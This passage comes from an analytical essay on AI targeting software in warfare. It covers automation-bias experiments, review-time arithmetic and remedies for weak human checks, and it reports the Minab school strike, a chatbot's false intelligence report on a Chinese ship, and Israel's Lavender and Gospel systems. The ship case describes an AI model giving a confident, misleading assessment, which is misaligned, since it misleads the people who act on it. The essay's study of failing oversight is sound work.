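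The lack of public cases is only moderate evidence that no armed force has changed from human approval to human veto. Armed forces keep their settings and approval records secret, and the change might take only one line in a configuration file. American policy doesn't rule out the change by requiring a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that officials and experts often cite such a Pentagon requirement, although none exists.

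The technical obstacles to automated command are getting smaller, since software can already find targets, assign units and transmit orders. Annett and Giordano argue that the commercial model of AI agents as "primary drivers" is unsuitable for military command, and that software should support human judgement instead.

The best argument for automatic engagement in air defence is the lack of time for anything else, but this applies to far fewer attacks on ground targets. A bridge or a headquarters will usually still be there in an hour. A mobile rocket launcher is harder because it may drive away five minutes after it fires. But if transmission takes one minute and the attacking rocket's flight takes two, an officer still has two minutes to look at the image and ask a question, twice as long as the Patriot crew had.

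## Whether people check what the software recommends

An officer who spends two minutes looking for mistakes can catch some of them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people check machines, first in aviation and later in medicine, but few of their experiments have used military tasks.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. For example, nobody looks for a real launcher because the software didn't mark it.

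The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

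A test has to measure whether people reject the software's good advice as well as whether they follow its bad advice, because someone who ignored the software completely would never follow bad advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how well people catch errors together with how often they leave correct output alone.

### West Point cadets and the public

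In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a little extra credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice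 using only the aircraft's visible features.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in the main comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row are higher because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

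Cadets also relied more on an adviser they believed was well tested. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the public responded almost equally to both. The cadets' response is sensible, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. A supplier who exaggerated its test results might mislead cadets more than the public.

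The experiment doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and the adjusted analysis found no significant effect from knowing more about AI. The public's practice score was also close to what guessing would produce, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully account for this difference in skill. The cadets' result is based on 20 cases of following wrong advice, and they were students working at a screen with no lives at stake.

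The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their count of 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. If it includes all of those rounds, some of the 44 percent had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI's advice matched. The researchers also caution that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

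The test did not cover errors of omission, because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice. The result therefore does not show whether an officer would notice a launcher that the software had missed.

### Earlier experiments

The 702 members of the public came from a larger study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course could make them rely on software more.

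That curve includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so it measures reliance on advice more than bias. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well during practice.

A simulated drone mission produced a much worse result. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

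The robot told people that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent, close to chance.

The results of the two experiments probably differ largely because the cadets could check an aircraft's features against a guide, while the drone participants had only their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. Holbrook and colleagues say they designed the task to create uncertainty, not to model real military procedures. Participants could reasonably doubt their own memory in that situation, although they were mistaken to trust the robot.

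Medical research also suggests that people defer more when advice is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. But even experts with the evidence in front of them can defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

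An officer with two minutes to approve a target can check the software's label "launcher" against the drone video. If the software instead claims that a particular man belongs to an armed group, based on months of intercepted calls, the officer can check much less of the evidence in that time. Approval is a stronger safeguard in the first case, even if the procedure is the same.

### How much time each target gets

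A campaign that attacks 1,000 targets in 24 hours is now plausible. Kahn and colleagues credit decision support software with helping the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period in 2026. If one team approved all 1,000 strikes, it would have 86.4 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel, without breaks, would have 14.4 minutes for each.

Neither number measures how long anyone reviewed a target. Staffs prepare many targets in advance, and the final approval may be the shortest part of the work. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike at 2:47 in the morning. In this scenario, intelligence staff from an allied country have already spent 16 hours studying activity around the target, so counting only the 90 seconds would leave out nearly all the human work.

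Preparing 1,000 targets at 16 hours each would take 16,000 hours. If software did most of that work, the same 1,000 strikes might involve very little human preparation, and the final check would matter far more. Preparation also goes out of date, so if analysts finished a file in March and a family moved into the building in May, the file would not include them.

Too little time seems to make checking worse, though more time doesn't guarantee that people check better. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure made automation bias errors more severe but did not significantly increase how often people made them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, found that participants short of time put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced its output. Some said they had kept interacting with the AI without really thinking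 about the content. A log showing that an officer opened three windows and spent four minutes on a strike is therefore weak evidence of a careful review.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that pass a human check depends on the number of recommendations, the share that are wrong, and the share of wrong ones that people catch. The table is based on an assumed error rate of 2 percent.

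| Recommendations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

If software makes ten times as many recommendations with the same error rate, and people check them equally well, ten times as many errors get through. If the extra work also cuts the share of errors people catch from 90 to 50 percent, fifty times as many get through.

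These percentages are illustrative, and the Pentagon has published no such rates for Maven. A test in education found a catch rate below both figures. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, officers reviewing 1,000 recommendations would catch about 9 of the 20 errors and reject 98 good recommendations. More than nine in ten of their objections would be mistaken, and a commander who noticed this might well tell them to object less.

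Rare errors are also harder to find, so software that is nearly always right can make its users worse at noticing its mistakes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of the items they were searching for when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that detection is also worse when the rate is 2 percent, which is the software's error rate in the table.

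Accurate software is still worth having. Based on that experiment's figures, 1,000 images would leave 35 missed items in the first case and only 3 in the second. But a commander who knows how well officers caught errors in an older, less accurate system can't assume they will do as well with a better one.

### Remedies

Training is the most common proposal. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend teaching operators, commanders and technical staff how this software fails. The cadet and radiology results are consistent with some benefit from training or experience, but neither experiment trained one group and compared it with an untrained one. What people learn also matters, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system. Practice with wrong recommendations, followed by feedback, seems more promising than a lecture on automation bias.

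Software can also show how uncertain its recommendations are. In the article on The Cove, an imaginary commander sees a confidence score of 0.94, and the article suggests that operators read such scores aloud along with the name of the model and the source of its data. If the score is accurate, about 6 in every 100 such recommendations are wrong, but operators can't tell from the score which ones. The score may also become inaccurate when the weather or the enemy's camouflage changes.

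Explanations have a mixed record of helping people check an AI's advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

Confidence scores could at least help a headquarters choose which recommendations to examine most closely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers helped when the model was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the model's answers, avoided this imbalance. A dashboard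 could likewise have an officer describe what she sees in a video before it displays the label. That probably isn't enough by itself, because the drone participants also answered before getting the robot's answer and still changed their minds.

Forced delays have not worked well in searches for rare items. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, write that delays can stop people from pressing the wrong button out of habit in simple searches, but that longer search times did not reduce misses in a difficult one. Software that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds might therefore prevent mistaken presses without making anyone examine the target.

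Extra review time is more useful if the reviewer can look things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that checked financial drafts for a single wrong figure. With one lookup in the original accounts, the model found a third of the errors, and with nine it found all of them. People may behave differently, but an officer also needs access to the original evidence to benefit much from a longer review.

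A second check could help a great deal if the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and each checker catches half of the errors. If their misses are independent, 5 errors get through, compared with 10 for a single checker. The second checker adds nothing if both always miss the same errors. Chen and Howe cite research in which paired searchers tended to miss the same items. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the results for double checking as mixed.

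The second person should therefore have different information, or at least not know what the first one decided. The headquarters that served as a second check in 2003 failed in this way when it confirmed the mistaken track of the Navy F/A-18. The Cove proposes a second authority only for riskier strikes, such as those with a high chance of harming civilians, which would keep the workload manageable.

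Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further and want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. If there were three stages and each review took ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, enough to occupy about 21 teams around the clock for a day. If an army adopted this rule without adding reviewers or limiting the number of targets, its reviewers would probably approve targets quickly without checking them carefully.

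Planted errors have the best experimental support, although they have drawbacks. Airports already use them by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback helped them find more of the rare Ts, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

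In their later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the planted items resembled the real ones. Planting mislabelled trucks might therefore teach officers to spot mislabelled trucks without helping them notice an outdated address. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a similar method, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, was the only one of seven remedies to work in an earlier set of experiments, though it also caused more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with double screening and found no clear improvement in people's ability to tell real cases from harmless ones.

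Planting errors in a command system is dangerous, because a software fault could send a real order to attack a fake target. It is safer to plant them during exercises with the weapons disconnected. Even if this didn't improve anyone's checking, a commander could measure what share of errors his officers catch, at least under exercise conditions. Armies should measure this before they rely on human approval as a safeguard.

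### When saved time reduces mistakes

Supporters of the software reasonably reply that staffs without AI also make mistakes, as the human planners in DASH 3 did, and that the time it saves can be spent on checking. Oversight can work well under the right conditions. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists caught most of an AI's false statements, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall.

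Ignoring good advice can also lead to worse decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who had it gained much less from it than they could have.

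Suppose an unaided staff chooses 100 targets a day and gets 5 percent wrong, which makes five mistakes. If software chose the targets and was wrong 2 percent of the time, and officers caught half of its errors, one mistake would remain. If the officers spent the time they saved on checking and caught 90 percent, only 0.2 would remain. But if the commander used the software to attack 1,000 targets a day and the officers still caught half of the errors, ten mistakes a day would remain, twice as many as the unaided staff made. At that catch rate, the software would match the unaided staff's five mistakes a day at 500 targets.

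The daily total of mistakes can also mislead. If a war has a fixed list of 1,000 targets, an unaided staff would make 50 mistakes over ten days, while a staff using the faster method would make ten in one day. The faster method is then clearly better, unless the extra days would have brought new information or a ceasefire. It can become worse if speed encourages commanders to add targets they would otherwise have left alone, or if officers under pressure catch far fewer errors.

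The saved time is therefore most likely to reduce mistakes when the target list is limited, the evidence is easy to check and commanders reserve the time for checking. Mistakes are more likely to increase when the software keeps finding new targets and headquarters reward speed. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect more autonomous systems to lead to more mistakes, because a faster pace leaves less time to deliberate and consistent performance makes users less questioning. They report no experiment of their own, but the findings on time pressure and rare errors give some support to both reasons. Urgent targets are the hardest case, since a commander can't postpone them to give officers more time to check.

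## Errors that passed through systems with human approval

On 28 February 2026, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was not an urgent target, since it had stood there for years and would still have been there the next day.

People had approved that strike. People also set out to board a Chinese ship because of a false report, and approved attacks in Gaza on men whom software had listed as militants. The software's role differed in each case, and most of what the public knows about it comes from leaks.

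### The school in Minab

The strike came on the opening day of the US campaign against Iran. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets that day, in a barrage that Maven made possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The same round number has probably been used for both the targets suggested and the targets struck. If both figures were exact, officers would have rejected almost none of the suggestions, but no public figure shows how many they turned down.

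The school building used to be part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. But others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share data with each other.

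The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies American commands with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used that entry to produce the coordinates for the missile. Just Security, a legal and policy site, writes that the officers reportedly didn't check the entry against current images, although public satellite images showed by then that the building was in civilian use. The school also had its own website.

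Three sources told CNN that the military software used to develop targets had repeatedly alerted staff to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026).

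It isn't clear whether the school's own entry carried an alert or whether the warnings covered Iranian targets in bulk. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, it would have done little to help commanders choose which to check first. They still had a reason to check, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out.

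The role of outdated data is fairly well established, although no inquiry has been published. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to old data. Two people confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the investigation pointed to an American strike. A general from outside Central Command then took over the investigation and submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress.

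Central Command was still holding that report in July, when lawmakers demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. President Trump told Fox News that he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

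This secrecy may also have affected later strikes. Cohen's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. They also say that nobody ordered the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. But a US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

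Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

Maven's role in the strike is less clear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but also says the school was on an AI-generated target list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

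These accounts could all be right. If Maven proposed the site because of the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry, people were responsible for the wrong label and the software passed it on. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. For example, a staff that picks targets faster from the same database will also tend to pick more of its outdated entries.

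Palantir has since upgraded Maven. According to Keating, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the upgrades aim to make the system recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. This should help if Maven can access newer information, since comparing the outdated entry with a recent image might have revealed the wall. Rereading the entry alone would have given the same wrong answer.

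Keating doesn't say what happens when the new check finds a problem. Maven might hold the target until an analyst has looked at it, or it might show one more warning that a hurried commander can dismiss. The commanders in February already had warnings, so only a hold would have been a change for them. No test results for the upgrades are public.

### The Chinese ship

During the same war, in spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.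 Schuler's account does not connect the chatbot to Maven.

The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military halted the operation.

The familiar format apparently made the mistake look like conventional analysis. The mixture of sources may have made it more convincing. A reader who saw public records and intercepted signals both pointing to nuclear parts would normally assume that two sources agreed, but a chatbot had made the connection between them.

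Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention how uncertain their sources are. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from.

CNN first reported the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Other outlets repeated it, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they relied on the same four anonymous people and so did not independently confirm it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN.

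CNN also couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check one source's claim that the report was "entirely false". The claim that it "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That seems likely, but confirming it would require more detail about what the analyst and later readers checked.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

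Israel has used two AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to an armed group, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Lavender recommends people as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call, in testimony shared with The Guardian, that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men with suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

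The best-known figure for the Gospel comes from Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023. He said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the war of May 2021 its target division produced 100 a day, half of which Israel attacked. At that rate, Israel would have attacked about 550 of the division's targets over the eleven days of the war, but only around 200 of the 1,500 targets it struck came from the Gospel. Kohavi was describing a division with hundreds of people, so the software shouldn't be credited with all the targets it produced.

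Human review seems to have become much shorter after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Guardian's sources said that in earlier wars, staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser signed off. After the attack, commanders pressed for more targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

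If that officer handled three dozen targets a day, his reviews took 12 minutes in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken six hours, which one person could do in a working day. He may have had other duties, but the number of targets alone doesn't explain such short reviews. Another officer defended the practice, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the time and staff needed for a full check and that the software's margin of error was therefore acceptable.

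The Israeli military reportedly approved broad use of Lavender after checking a sample of its list of suspected armed group members and finding it 90 percent accurate. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not the number of people wrongly attacked. The public accounts don't explain how the reviewers determined who belonged to an armed group.

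Some of the harm came from the method of attack. The officers said that Israel preferred to attack low-ranking militants at home, and two of them said it typically used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house. Such a strike could kill a family even when Lavender had correctly identified the man as a militant.

The Israeli military says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It describes the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't refute the six officers' accounts of what they saw people do, because analysts may not have followed it.

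Israel's use of the Gospel is well documented, partly through the military's own statements. The evidence for Lavender's role comes mostly from the six officers. Their testimony is good evidence that very short reviews happened, but the 20-second figure comes from one person and can't be treated as an average for the war.

### Which errors another approval would catch

Requiring another person's approval, the obvious response to these cases, would help with some kinds of error but not others.

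| Kind of error | Example | Would another approval have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the information going in is wrong | The Minab school was still listed as part of a naval base | Only if the approver had a newer source |
| Model: the software draws a wrong conclusion | The chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo | Yes, if the approver opened the underlying intelligence |
| Interface: people can't see what they need, or a display looks more reliable than it is | The analyst's note about Minab stayed out of view, and the ship report looked like conventional analysis | Probably not, if the approver saw the same screen or report |
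| Policy: the rules or commanders' choices let errors through | Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence, and Israel reportedly accepted a 10 percent error rate | Only if the approver had the authority and the will to refuse |

This sorting is rough. The ship's manifest could have been misleading, which would make that case partly a data error. Outsiders can't tell whether Lavender's mistakes came from its data or its model. The Gospel had a known data problem. In 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that it had records of targets but not of what analysts had examined and rejected, and developers need both to teach software the difference. The military may have fixed this since.

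The Minab strike was already subject to several layers of checking. TRT World cites New York Times reporting that targeting involves multiple agencies and that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. Another officer with the same file would probably have approved the strike too, much as a second headquarters confirmed a mistaken Patriot track in 2003. But an officer with a recent photograph would have had a real chance of stopping it.

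A software rule might have worked better than another signature. It could keep any target with an old entry out of the plan until somebody has compared the entry with a recent image. If, for example, 200 of the 1,000 targets had old entries and each comparison took ten minutes, ten analysts could finish in under three and a half hours. The United States and Israel struck first, so they could have done this work before the war began. The rule would be much harder to follow for a rocket launcher that is about to drive away.

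Human review did stop the boarding of the ship, but very late. It worked because the officials went back to the evidence instead of rereading the report. If someone had done the same before the report circulated, the aircraft would not have taken off.

In Gaza, another approver with more than 20 seconds and access to the intelligence behind a listing might have noticed that a man was on the list by mistake. But that approver would have been working under the same policy, and if commanders allowed the bombing of a junior militant's home, the approver would have had no error to report. Changing that outcome would have required different limits on whom to attack, where, and with how many civilian deaths.

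### How often such errors happen

These cases don't provide an error rate. If the school were the only wrong target among the 1,000 on the first day, the rate would be 0.1 percent, but that is a minimum. Reporters might never have heard about a missile that destroyed an empty warehouse wrongly listed as a barracks, and the military might not have noticed the error either.

Errors that software prevented are even harder to count. If an alert led an officer to remove a clinic from a target list, the only record would probably be in a classified log. The alerts before the Minab strike suggest that the software can flag doubtful targets. Nobody has published how often commanders acted on such alerts, so the one known failure may have come after many that they heeded or after a long habit of ignoring them.

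A fair test would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that didn't. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, comes closest. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against claims that AI has already made American strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for them could have changed at the same time. The military also keeps secret how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven's algorithms.

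Software's role in a strike may become public years after the strike itself. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, when Katrina Manson described it in her book.

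## Why watchdogs warn of war on autopilot

"War on autopilot" is shorthand for a group of warnings and doesn't seem to be any watchdog's own slogan. Two articles use similar phrases. Klare warned of "automated war" in *The Pentagon's Next Project* (2020), and the summary of John Arquilla's essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) mentions more trouble "when the bots take the controls".

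Watchdogs used to worry mainly about autonomous weapons. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called on the United States in *A.I. Joe* (2024) to renounce them and to write into law that only people can launch nuclear weapons. The concern has since spread to software that only makes recommendations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) leaves autonomous weapons to a separate campaign and concentrates on AI that supports decisions to use force. It asks states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

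People other than campaigners share this concern. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Jordan Schneider says in his introduction to an interview with the political scientist Michael Horowitz that the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with "generals over-trusting their dashboards". The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision support systems and found that both affect people's role in targeting decisions.

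Some of the warnings therefore apply to software that armies already use, while others assume more automation than any army has publicly adopted.

| Warning | Does it apply while people approve every strike? |
|---|---|
| Approval becomes a formality | Yes |
| Nobody answers for a mistake | Yes |
| Two automated commands react to each other faster than leaders can intervene | Mostly not, although software could still steer people towards escalation |
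| Too few people control too much of the force | Partly, because people still carry out most orders but may know little about them |
| Dependence on a few companies weakens public scrutiny | Yes |

### When approval becomes a formality

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing warned that targeting could move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts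 Boston. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had already called on armies to stop using AI for targeting.

The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), signed by Amnesty International and other organisations, describes AI-accelerated warfare as "rubber-stamping killing at speed and at scale". In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also fear that human oversight could become a formality. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, anticipates AI agents that shape or make battlefield decisions and need people only for final approval.

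The argument holds only if software gives each person more to decide, people check less well as a result, and commanders accept this instead of adding reviewers or time. The experiments on human checking give some support to the second premise, but there is much less public evidence on the other two. In written testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, reported four times as many users and eight times as much daily AI data consumption. Consumption per user therefore doubled, which could mean that each officer had twice as much to check, or that officers asked the software twice as many questions before deciding.

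Officials reply that people are still in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a clip aired in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump has also said humans make the lethal decisions. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* notes that a Palantir executive gave the BBC the same assurance but added "That's the current setup".

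These statements don't really answer the warning, since a person can make the final decision and still add nothing to it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice". She cited an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of AI to translate intercepted Arabic. The software had confused a word for "payment" with one for "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake, so the example also shows that a human check can work, but Khlaaf argues that people under time pressure will often not double-check.

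The Pentagon could make a better case by showing which part of the process got faster. Stanley said that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Suppose a staff used to spend 48 hours assembling a strike and one hour reviewing it, and software cuts the assembly to one hour. The whole process then takes two hours instead of 49, with the review unchanged. If the staff also cuts the review to one minute, the total is about an hour. Both cases are a large drop in total time, so the weeks-to-hours figure can't show whether approval became a formality. Figures on review times would help.

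The law requires an attacker to take all "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time there is. Human Rights Watch also argues that a force that chose a fast, AI-enabled method can't then use lack of time as an excuse. This is persuasive for a strike on a building that will still be there the next day, such as the school in Minab. It is less clearly so for a whole campaign, where a commander may hurry because the enemy will move its launchers after the first day, which makes the enemy partly responsible for the time pressure.

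Another objection is that compulsory approval can do harm. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that requiring one can overload people already under stress and make accidents more likely. For example, an officer who has to approve 39 routine requests may have little attention left for a doubtful fortieth. This is a good argument against requiring the same approval for everything, but it doesn't show that the doubtful request should go ahead unreviewed.

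The Amnesty International statement goes furthest. It says that no technical or procedural fix, including a "human in the loop", can currently prevent the harm. The experiments on checking don't support a claim that strong, because people did catch errors when they had time and could see the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is more moderate, sees value in faster command decisions but warns that too little time turns approval into a rubber stamp. A House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

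### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a strike destroys a clinic. A clerk did not update the database, a data team set the software to flag more buildings, and a company wrote the ranking algorithm. An officer approved the strike in a minute, and a general had demanded more targets that day. Each can truthfully say that the others together contributed more. Criminal law usually looks for someone who knew what would happen or recklessly ignored the risk, and perhaps none of them did.

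Human Rights Watch calls this an accountability gap. Khlaaf goes further and says people often use AI to "launder accountability" by blaming the machine for their own decisions.

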